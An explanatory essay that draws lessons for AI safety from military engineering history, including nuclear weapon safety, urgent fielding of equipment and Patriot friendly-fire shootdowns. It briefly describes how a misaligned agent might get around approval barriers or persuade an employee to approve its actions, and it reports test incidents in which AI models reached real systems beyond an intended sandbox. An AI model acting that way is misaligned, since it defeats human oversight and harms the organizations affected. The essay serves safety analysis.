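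Use control caused more resentment. Stevens remembers the military's hostility toward Walske over permissive action links, which an Air Force officer expressed to Stevens at a social gathering. A Livermore scientist could not get clearance to tour bases in Europe, and people openly blamed the scientist's support for more advanced locks.

The laboratories had their own reasons not to press the issue. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He argued, among other things, that far more people worked on making sure the weapons would go off when intended than on preventing accidental detonation. Sandia's managers recalled the memo and kept one copy in a file. Stevens, who had reviewed it, thought it ignored Sandia's achievements and would help the laboratory's critics. But Walske consulted Brumleve, among others, about the new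 standard, and Brumleve's complaints helped bring about Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

Some compromises remain. Explosives that are very hard to set off make accidents much less dangerous, but they are heavier and bulkier than the usual kind, so not every American warhead uses them.

### Barriers around an AI model

Surety is attractive for frontier models because engineers can verify a barrier without understanding what is behind it, as with the F-16's ground-avoidance system. A metal enclosure, for example, keeps lightning out regardless of its contents. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of using AI in nuclear forces, lists the ability to isolate a system when it fails as one feature of a lower-risk use.

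A company with an AI agent that prepares payments could isolate it by giving its computer no direct connection to the bank. As a unique signal, the company could require an approval code that only a separate device held by an employee can generate. As a weak link, it could issue the agent credentials that expire every ten minutes unless a monitoring program renews them, so that a crash of the monitor also disables the agent. Engineers can build and test all of these safeguards without looking inside the model.

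They would still have to look for common causes of failure. If one administrator account controls the network, the approval system and the monitor, anyone who gets into that account can defeat all three.

A harder problem is that a model may try to get past the barrier. Engineers can show that lightning is very unlikely to produce the right pattern of pulses, but they have no comparable figure for an agent that searches for a way around the approval code or persuades the employee to enter it. In this respect, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is more like a disloyal crew member than a fire. Nuclear forces guard against disloyalty with screening, codes and a second person, but they have never claimed one-in-a-million confidence that these measures work.

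Warheads are also easier to safeguard because they sit idle. Their strong links stay locked for decades and unlock at most once. A company buys an AI agent to act all day, and an employee who has to approve hundreds of its payments may stop reading them.

Safeguards inside the model are even less likely to be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of making AI models safe with seven conditions that could make them fail. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10 billion times if they were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed together. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many of their weaknesses, though not all. These include a sudden jump in what models can do and developers' unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", a loss of performance or some other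 drawback of making a system safe. The Army objected to the extra switch for the same reason. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other outside controls.

Experiments with AI-written software give more direct evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if they had failed independently, as is also true of programs by separate human teams. Letting five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

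Dung and Mai conclude that a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons than those already in place can be worth more than a better one that fails for the same reasons. The formula for two barriers supports this conclusion.

### Proposals for a numerical standard

Sandia has applied surety principles to nuclear reactors and the transport of nuclear materials. In 2008, long before today's AI models existed, its engineers proposed extending these principles to "cognitive systems" in *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt et al., 2008).

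Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose the closest recent counterpart to the Walske criteria, for AI in the networks that warn of nuclear attack and transmit launch orders. They want nuclear powers to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year. They argue that a promise to keep a human in control sets no limit on risk. They base their proposal on civilian nuclear regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation and left designers some freedom in how to meet it.

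To check compliance, analysts would draw an *event tree*, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong in turn. Suppose an AI system reports a nonexistent attack once a year. An automatic cross-check misses one in 1,000 of these errors, and operators and then the leaders they advise each miss one in 100 of those that reach them. Multiplying these rates gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, which is the proposed limit. But if the operators see only data that has passed through the cross-check, they may repeat all its mistakes. The risk would then be one launch in 100,000 years, though the only change in the diagram would be the operators' miss rate, which somebody had to guess.

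Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, gives reasons to expect such connections in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems could influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing it was involved, and that no current simulation can capture the whole network in a real crisis. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

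The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency jointly assess AI for false outputs, excessive trust by operators and weak security, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk.

The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. It is named after Arthur Compton, who weighed the risk of a runaway reaction before the first atomic bomb test. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) counters that there is no scientific way to determine such odds,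 and that people who estimate them define "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Compton's colleagues could work from measured nuclear reactions, but AI companies have no comparable theory for calculating how likely a model is to escape control.

A related framework, which Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber wrote with Tegmark and others, would try to supply the theory. They discuss it in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Warhead designers had something like the first two. They knew how metals melt, and they used a threshold of four pounds of TNT to define the event they had to prevent. A similar standard for AI could start with events that are equally easy to define,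 such as a payment without approval or a copy of the model leaving the company's computers.

Even then, critics doubt that the engineering would transfer well. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks (2024)* treats the layered protection of reactors as a useful example but lists several differences. Frontier models are software, so duplicating components helps less. Their safeguards' failure rates are also harder to estimate, and the models can fail in more ways than a reactor can. A company can understand a barrier as thoroughly as Bloomfield and Rushby require for very high confidence, but it cannot understand the model behind the barrier that well, so any number it can justify applies only to harms that the barrier can stop.

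Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to who would choose the number. They argue that engineers should estimate risks and that society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide which to accept. They accuse AI companies of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from older industries while using talk of an arms race with China to justify lower standards. They note that the United States wrote its nuclear safety standards during an actual arms race.

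The history of the Walske criteria supports only part of this argument. An earlier Pentagon study had proposed tolerating one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in 100,000 years and one accidental atomic bomb explosion in 125 years, assuming the public would accept such accidents about as often as major natural disasters. Apparently no one consulted the public. Walske also settled the 1968 limits privately, with advice from the engineers who would have to meet them. But he represented the Pentagon, which received the weapons, and could impose a limit on the laboratories that designed them. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025 that legislatures and regulators had yet to agree on a limit for AI.

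## Fielding first and testing later under urgent need

Sandia's engineers could spend years burning circuit boards because the weapons they wanted to make safer sat in storage. A unit that loses soldiers to roadside bombs every week can't wait that long for better vehicles, and may gladly accept ones with known faults. For such cases, the Pentagon lets a force in combat make a formal request, called an *urgent operational need*, which buyers try to meet faster than the normal process allows, usually with less testing.

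*Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, quotes a slogan that explains the reasoning: a solution that is 80 percent right and arrives in seven or eight weeks is worth much more than one that is 95 percent right and arrives in two years.

### From request to disposal

A commander who is in a war zone or preparing to go to one makes the request. According to DAU, it has to describe an equipment gap that could lead to deaths or make a critical mission fail. Officials outside the unit then decide whether they agree. The commander's own service decides on needs specific to that service, and the Joint Staff decides on joint needs.

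Under the Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), the service that takes on an approved request appoints a program manager and an official who will make the main decisions. They look for something they can deliver in less than two years, preferably a proven product that needs little development. Spending may not exceed $525 million for development and testing or about $3.1 billion for purchases, in 2020 dollars. If nothing suitable can arrive in time, they can send a partial solution first. When comparing options, they must consider both the risks of the equipment and the risk to the commander if no help arrives.

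Most programs need a long master plan for testing, but an urgent program usually needs only a short one. If the program is on the oversight list of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), that office must still approve the plan. Troops or testers must then try the equipment in an operational test before it deploys, though DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* notes that this is usually only an assessment. For programs not on the list, the service decides how much testing to do.

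DOT&E must receive test plans 60 days before testing starts. This notice period alone is longer than the seven or eight weeks in the slogan, so a program on the list could hardly move that fast without an exception.

The buyers don't have to fix every fault before delivery, even faults that affect safety. The deciding official asks the users which faults they can accept. Troops receive a list of the known hazards with the equipment so they can adjust their tactics. Testers finish testing after deployment, in the field if possible and otherwise by collecting the users' opinions.

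DOT&E's Director also has to write an early fielding report when the military sends a major weapon to war early. DOT&E published more than 20 of these in the years after 2009, when many urgent requests came from Iraq and Afghanistan. The available data limit how good such a report can be. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 10 of 28 evaluations lacked enough data from early fielding and early testing for a full assessment. Skipping early tests is particularly harmful because they reveal new problems at a higher rate than later tests do, according to an earlier DOT&E review.

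Within a year after the equipment is fielded, an official reviews how well it has worked, what accidents it has caused and whether anyone will need it in the long run. The military service can then scrap it, turn it into a permanent program or keep it only for the current operation, a decision it must renew at least every two years. Turning an urgent purchase into a permanent program was awkward in practice. In 2016 the Pentagon's head of acquisition wrote that the department's rules did not explain how to do it.

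Britain has a similar process. Its guidance, *Procuring urgent capability requirements*, lets buyers change the usual balance between time, performance and cost, though they still have to consider value for money.

### What the autonomous weapons waiver leaves in place

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviews of autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent request. The waiver removes both approvals and the checks officials would have made before giving them.

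Urgent need does not remove the legal review, which a separate part of the directive requires. Testers must still try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, however the Pentagon buys it. The service must also train the operators and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests.

But the directive doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The senior officials would normally judge that. After a waiver, the decision falls to the service that wants the weapon and, for programs on its list, to DOT&E. The directive also sets no expiry date for a waiver, so it would let an autonomous weapon skip its senior review permanently, whereas a truck bought under the urgent rules gets a review within a year.

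### The Predator's failed test

The Predator drone began in 1994 as an experiment in watching an area from the air for most of a day. It flew over Bosnia in 1995, five years before its main operational test. That test used an unarmed version, and in 2001 DOT&E reported that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable. It located targets inaccurately, its communications were poor, and even rain limited what it could do. It also broke down too often.

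By then the Air Force was already turning the Predator into an armed aircraft. It test-fired Hellfire missiles from one in February 2001. Armed Predators entered combat in Afghanistan that October, although the testers had never evaluated an armed version.

The test report and the decision to use the aircraft were both reasonable. The testers judged the Predator against its requirements, which included missions it could not reliably perform in poor weather, while commanders in Afghanistan judged it against their alternatives. Little else could circle over one place for most of a day and send back live video without risking a crew. Bad weather did bring down a Predator within a month of the start of the war, and crashes and enemy fire had already destroyed a large share of those built. But each loss cost a few million dollars and killed no pilot.

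Crews who knew from the report that rain was a problem could plan around it, but the report could not help with problems that came from the new mission. In February 2002 a CIA Predator killed three men near Zhawar Kili in eastern Afghanistan. American officials defended the strike, but local people said the men were villagers collecting scrap metal. If the local people were right, the aircraft did what its operators wanted, but the operators had misunderstood what they were watching. A test of how accurately an unarmed drone locates a target would not have measured that kind of error.

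The Predator became more reliable as crews and engineers gained experience, and the Air Force flew it until 2018.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005 a Marine general in Iraq, Dennis Hejlik, signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, or MRAPs. An MRAP has a high, V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below. South Africa had used similar vehicles for decades. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Marine officials had stopped processing the request that August. The Marines relied instead on more heavily armored Humvees, whose flat undersides gave much less protection against buried bombs. The two-year delay, which had nothing to do with testing, ended in 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top buying priority and mass purchases began.

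Production then moved quickly. The Pentagon set few requirements, chose proven technology and gave contracts to nine companies. It tested sample vehicles, dropped some designs, and ordered thousands of vehicles in the remaining designs before operational testing was complete. By the end of 2007 the manufacturers were building more than 1,000 a month. When testers or troops found a fault, the companies changed the vehicles still in production and mechanics repaired those already delivered.

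The weight and height that made the vehicles safe also caused their worst faults. MRAPs tipped over on soft or narrow roads. Of 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, almost 40 involved rollovers, some into canals where the crew could drown. The vehicles were also too heavy for many bridges and too clumsy for Afghanistan's mountain roads, so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter model. Buying from several companies had sped up delivery, but it left mechanics with several sets of spare parts to manage.

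The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 MRAPs for nearly $50 billion. That cost is more than ten times the spending limit in the 2019 rules, so such a large order would no longer qualify as an ordinary urgent purchase. As the wars wound down, the military scrapped or gave away thousands of the vehicles.

The number of lives MRAPs saved is disputed. Defense officials gave estimates as high as 40,000. That is hard to believe, because about 6,500 American troops had died in Iraq and Afghanistan by late 2012, and the estimate implies that about seven times as many would have died without MRAPs. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared Army units with different vehicles and found that replacing moderately armored vehicles with MRAPs did not clearly reduce deaths. Defenders of the program pointed to records of individual bomb attacks, which people in MRAPs survived much more often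 than people in Humvees.

Both observations could be correct. Insurgents built bigger bombs in response, and commanders may have sent the best-protected vehicles down the most dangerous roads. MRAPs very probably saved many lives, but nobody recorded the data needed to say how many, or whether cheaper vehicles would have saved nearly as many.

### Nobody counted the successes

The Predator and the MRAP are famous partly because they worked well enough to keep. A fair judgment of urgent fielding would also have to include the equipment that broke or that troops left in its crates. In 2010, GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully assess how well its urgent processes worked or measure how effective the equipment had been in the field. Urgent fielding therefore has no reliable success rate, even though feedback from the field was supposed to make up for the missing tests. In 2011, GAO counted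 at least 31 organizations that handled urgent needs and estimated that the Pentagon had spent at least $76.9 billion on those needs in six years.

The written rules for urgent purchases have some merit. In 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which bring testers in early, test repeatedly and regularly ask users for feedback. It found that the urgent process followed more of these practices than the main process for buying large weapons did. An urgent buyer working with a particular unit has good reasons to follow them.

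Recent test results from DOT&E are discouraging, though they cover all kinds of programs. In the 2025 fiscal year it judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the drop could easily be chance. DOT&E also rated 10 of 26 test efforts as partly or wholly inadequate. One reason was that some systems had reached troops before any operational testing. This also happens outside wartime. *DOT&E Says Navy Fielded New Torpedo Mods Before Testing Ended*, in Defense Daily, reports that the Navy fielded a version of its Mk 48 torpedo before early testing was finished.

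### Cutting the test office

Early fielding puts more work on the people who evaluate weapons afterward, but Defense Secretary Hegseth's order of May 2025 left fewer people to oversee that work. DOT&E had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It kept 30 civilian and 15 military positions. (The larger starting figures in some accounts count authorized positions, which may be vacant.)

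The Department of Defense claimed that the order would save more than $300 million a year. In August 2026, members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind that figure. Their letter, from Senator Warren's office, describes a cut of almost 80 percent to the testing office's budget.

The order also ended all contractor support within seven days. One of the contractors, a nonprofit institute, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff told GAO that losing access to the data hampered their oversight for about two months. The office could keep only one senior executive. It previously had several, whose rank put them on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapons programs.

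Hegseth may have been partly right to complain that the office delayed weapons, since GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes while weakening oversight.

The loss of oversight matters most for another fast route, the *middle tier of acquisition*, which skips many of the usual steps without requiring an urgent request from a force in combat. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of these programs. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). GAO also reported concerns that the services might be using fast routes to avoid operational testing. If so, their programs would be getting the reduced scrutiny of an urgent purchase without an emergency to justify it.

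The results have also become harder for outsiders to follow since DOT&E took down its public reports, which the Pentagon described as a security measure. POGO (2026) found that only the links had been removed. The files were still available in mid-August to anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO republished them. Oversight of AI in particular is thin. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026.

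### Counting delay as a risk

In the fall of 2026 Hegseth was just as impatient to field weapons that stop drones. Unauthorized drones had been flying over American bases, sometimes apparently in coordinated groups, while the weapons to stop them were held up awaiting safety reviews, radio frequencies and permission to connect to military networks. A September 28 memo ordered officials to treat delays in these approvals as operational risks. As Vincent reported, it also called for a single approval process that would cut the wait for network permission from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed testing.

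Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. Officials who delay or deny a request must record this as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue, but now go through the task force's legal adviser before reaching the Pentagon's lawyers. The corrected version also drops a sentence about how officials would coordinate a review before fielding. It isn't clear whether this changes the review or only removes the name of a lawyer who was supposed to help with it.

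Counting the risk of delay is sensible, and the urgent rules already do it. If Marine officials had been required to explain in writing why they stopped processing Hejlik's request, the MRAPs might have arrived sooner. But a safety reviewer who refuses a request must now report the refusal to an organization whose job is to get the weapons out quickly. Unless officials record the risks of a hasty approval just as carefully, reviewers will find it easier to approve requests than to refuse them. Many of these weapons will also protect bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where a jammer or a stray shot could endanger bystanders.

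### Releasing a model before its safety report

AI companies usually describe a new model's tests and known risks in a document called a model card or system card. In 2025 several released the model first:

- OpenAI released its research agent, Deep Research, on February 2 and its system card on February 25.
- Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later.
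- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

A company that documents its testing late may still have tested on time. Google, for example, said it had tested its model before release. But users had no way to check this, and the companies had less reason to fix a problem while no one could read about it yet.

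Early fielding of military equipment was easiest to defend when waiting would have done known harm to particular people. Troops were dying in Humvees while officials considered the mine-resistant MRAP. An AI company that delays a release by three weeks to finish a report mostly loses sales or its lead over a rival. Even if rivalry does force haste, losing a lead is a different kind of harm from soldiers' deaths. There can be exceptions, such as when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in hospital software. A model that can find and repair the flaw may then be worth releasing early, at least to the people who maintain the software.

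Starting with small numbers also helped. The Air Force had only a few dozen Predators in 2001, so a fault could do only limited damage before someone noticed. The MRAP program did not start small, and its vehicles needed repairs as a result. A popular chatbot can reach millions of people on its first day. A company can limit the damage by staging access, but calling a model "experimental" while anyone can use it does not reduce the number of users.

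Troops who receive urgent equipment are supposed to get a list of its known hazards at the same time. When a system card is published three weeks after the model, people who use the model in those weeks do so without such a list. The delay is a particular problem for organizations that adopt models quickly, including the Pentagon, which in 2026 set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Even a system card published with the model would not protect bystanders, because the victim of an AI-assisted fraud will not have read it, just as the villagers near Zhawar Kili had not read the Predator's test report.

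AI companies do better than armies at collecting feedback. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for failures across millions of conversations and correct some of them within days, while the Pentagon often didn't know whether its urgent purchases worked. But the company sees only the conversations, so it may never learn that someone used an answer to make a weapon. If it lets people download the model, it sees almost nothing of how they use it and can't take it back.

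The final condition is an end date, when someone has to decide again whether to keep the equipment. Companies usually retire models because they have a better one to sell. They could adopt the military rule by letting an early release expire after, say, 60 days unless the safety report is finished and a named executive renews the release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, takes a simpler approach. It requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, no later than the day they release it. Like the Director's report on a new weapon, this report doesn't have to be favorable.

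## What changed after automated air defenses shot down the wrong aircraft

Some faults in a weapon become known only after it has killed the wrong people. Investigators then explain what happened, officials promise changes, and years later somebody can check which changes they made. The best-documented case is the Army's Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military calls an attack on one's own or allied forces *fratricide*.

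### Two shootdowns and a damaged radar

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when the computer of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had no orders to shoot at aircraft, but they were allowed to defend the battery against such missiles, so the wrong classification meant they could fire. They sent the radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado.

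The next day an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired at anything. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that the computer could not launch missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this arrangement failed on April 2.

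Radar interference had produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters only wanted to prepare, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. Launchers were being kept on standby as a quick fix after the first shootdown, and in automatic mode this meant that the computer fired as soon as one came off standby. The interceptor had its own seeker for the final approach, which locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

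### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war. They probably stopped all nine missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, though two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile, Patriot had many chances to make even a rare mistake. To keep friendly aircraft down to 1 percent of its targets, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. Under the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, testers would have to observe about 1.35 million sorties without a mistake to show that the rate was that low.

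A single flight could pass several batteries, so there were even more chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft than there were sorties. The board estimated that the allies' roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

### What the investigators blamed

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the Tornado's loss. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, which made it broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the men on board. The Patriot crew had trained against generic threats but had little practice at recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably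 have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Defense Science Board considered all three incidents and listed identification as the first problem. The military's coded query system, Mode 4, had performed very poorly in the war and in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The board also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share a common picture of the sky, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its third complaint was that Patriot ran mostly automatically, with crews trained to trust it. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack but suited this war badly, so the board wanted operators to have more control.

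Hawley traced the shootdowns to much older decisions. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 war against Iraq, crews needed automatic mode to engage ballistic missiles, and their apparent success persuaded the Army to trust it.

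Operational tests had shown well before 2003 that Patriot misclassified targets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says that developers did not fully fix the problem and that the crews' training never included the warnings. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Officials assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no one had tested whether they could. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them to react quickly and not to question the system.

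Better identification equipment might have saved the Tornado, but it probably wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the crew that shot it down was firing at a missile that didn't exist. A link to another radar might have shown them that, which supports the Defense Science Board's second complaint. A tactical director who knew exactly what the order would do might also have prevented the shootdown, which supports Hawley's emphasis on training.

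Hawley had an interest in being proved right because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Army's board of inquiry also considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. The board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army taught them.

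### What the Army did about it

The first remedy was the most drastic. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Army's Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

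The Army then rewrote much of Patriot's software and tried out a new command post, the fire coordination center. Previously, two people in a van had conducted each engagement. The new center, modeled on the one in Aegis cruisers, would give engagement decisions to a team with a fuller picture of the sky. Hawley's group helped evaluate both changes in a 2006 operational test, where simulated fratricides and the errors that lead to them were still far too common.

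Part of the trouble was that the soldiers in the test had not learned to use the new equipment properly, which made it hard to judge whether the new center worked. It also led Army evaluators to conclude that the upgraded Patriot required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. Over the years, officials had usually dismissed such errors as isolated training issues to fix later, then left most of them unfixed.

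In 2007, Hawley was still fairly hopeful because the Army was planning to replace some of its drills with practice in thinking through unfamiliar situations. In 2017, he reported real but limited progress. The Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications.

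But training had not become much longer, and the Army had not adopted the new approach that researchers recommended. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When a test of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. The Air Force's restrictions also remained largely in place. Hawley's 2017 account is a personal essay without figures for training hours, so it shows the direction of change better than the amount.

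### Three other shootdowns

The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* made almost the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner climbing, but crew members, in the middle of a fight with Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending toward them like an attacking fighter. The Defense Science Board later proposed more operator control for Patriot, but that would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the operators already had control and misread accurate data. Navy investigators recommended a clearer display of altitude, and the Navy paid for years of research on how teams make decisions under stress. The incident was famous among specialists in human error, but Hawley found no mention of it in two decades of documents from the Army program responsible for Patriot's operators.

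In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases used by American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Iranian investigators later said that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the system's reading of the airliner's direction was off by more than 100 degrees. They said the operator failed to reach the command center and fired without permission. A Canadian team complained that Iran gave little evidence for this account. An Iranian court sentenced the unit's commander and nine others to prison in 2023, but Iran has published too little about its other remedies for outsiders to judge them.

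In December 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that traced that night's mistakes to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In its summary, the U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group. It also cited a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the practice of speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

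The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials stressed the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat. The *Gettysburg* and the *Vincennes* both had the kind of command center the Army had wanted to copy for Patriot. Giving more people a fuller picture didn't help enough when those people had not trained together or misread what they saw.

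### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On March 2, 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command in the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake.

A fighter, rather than another missile battery, may have been responsible. The next day, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A later report that a single fighter shot down all three F-15s remains uncorroborated, according to Janes. CENTCOM said it was investigating, but nine months later no findings appear to be public.

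An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Two days later, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. It isn't clear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation continues.

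The two incidents show that allies can still shoot down each other's aircraft more than 20 years after the Defense Science Board asked for better identification, but neither can yet count as a failure of automated air defense.

### Which remedies lasted

The Patriot case has the longest record of what happened to each kind of remedy.

| Remedy | Response to the 2003 shootdowns | What became of it |
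|---|---|---|
| Firing rules | The Air Force took over permission to fire | Similar limits still applied in 2017 |
| Identification equipment | The Defense Science Board called for a repair of Mode 4 | American forces retired Mode 4 in 2020 in favor of a successor, Mode 5 |
| Command links | The Army planned to move to MEADS, a better-connected system | The Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS, and the Army approved full production of another network in 2023 |
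| Training | The Army added examples of misidentification | The examples stayed, but courses grew little longer |
| Staffing | Investigators called for more experienced crews | Soldiers still changed jobs too soon in 2017 |

The firing restriction needed only an order, so it took effect almost immediately. It lasted, and keeping it in force cost no money, though it made Patriot less useful against missiles. New equipment took about 20 years, but units that have it are unlikely to go back to the old equipment.

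Training and experience fared worst. The Army has to pay for them again with every new group of soldiers, and they compete with everything else those soldiers have to do. Nobody can identify an aircraft that an extra month of practice saved. The Army's original warning against automatic mode shows that an inexpensive rule can lapse too. Crews followed it until they had a pressing reason to ignore it, and ignoring it then seemed to work.

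The *Gettysburg* investigation found weak training in another service two decades later, so the problem is probably not limited to Patriot. But most of the evidence about which changes lasted comes from one weapon and one observer.

### Anthropic's response in 2026

Anthropic also had to decide whether to change its practices after versions of its model Claude broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. No one was hurt, and the models were trying to complete their assigned exercises.

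Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three incidents the next day, began notifying the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The response was fast, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

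The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and disclosed it on September 9. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

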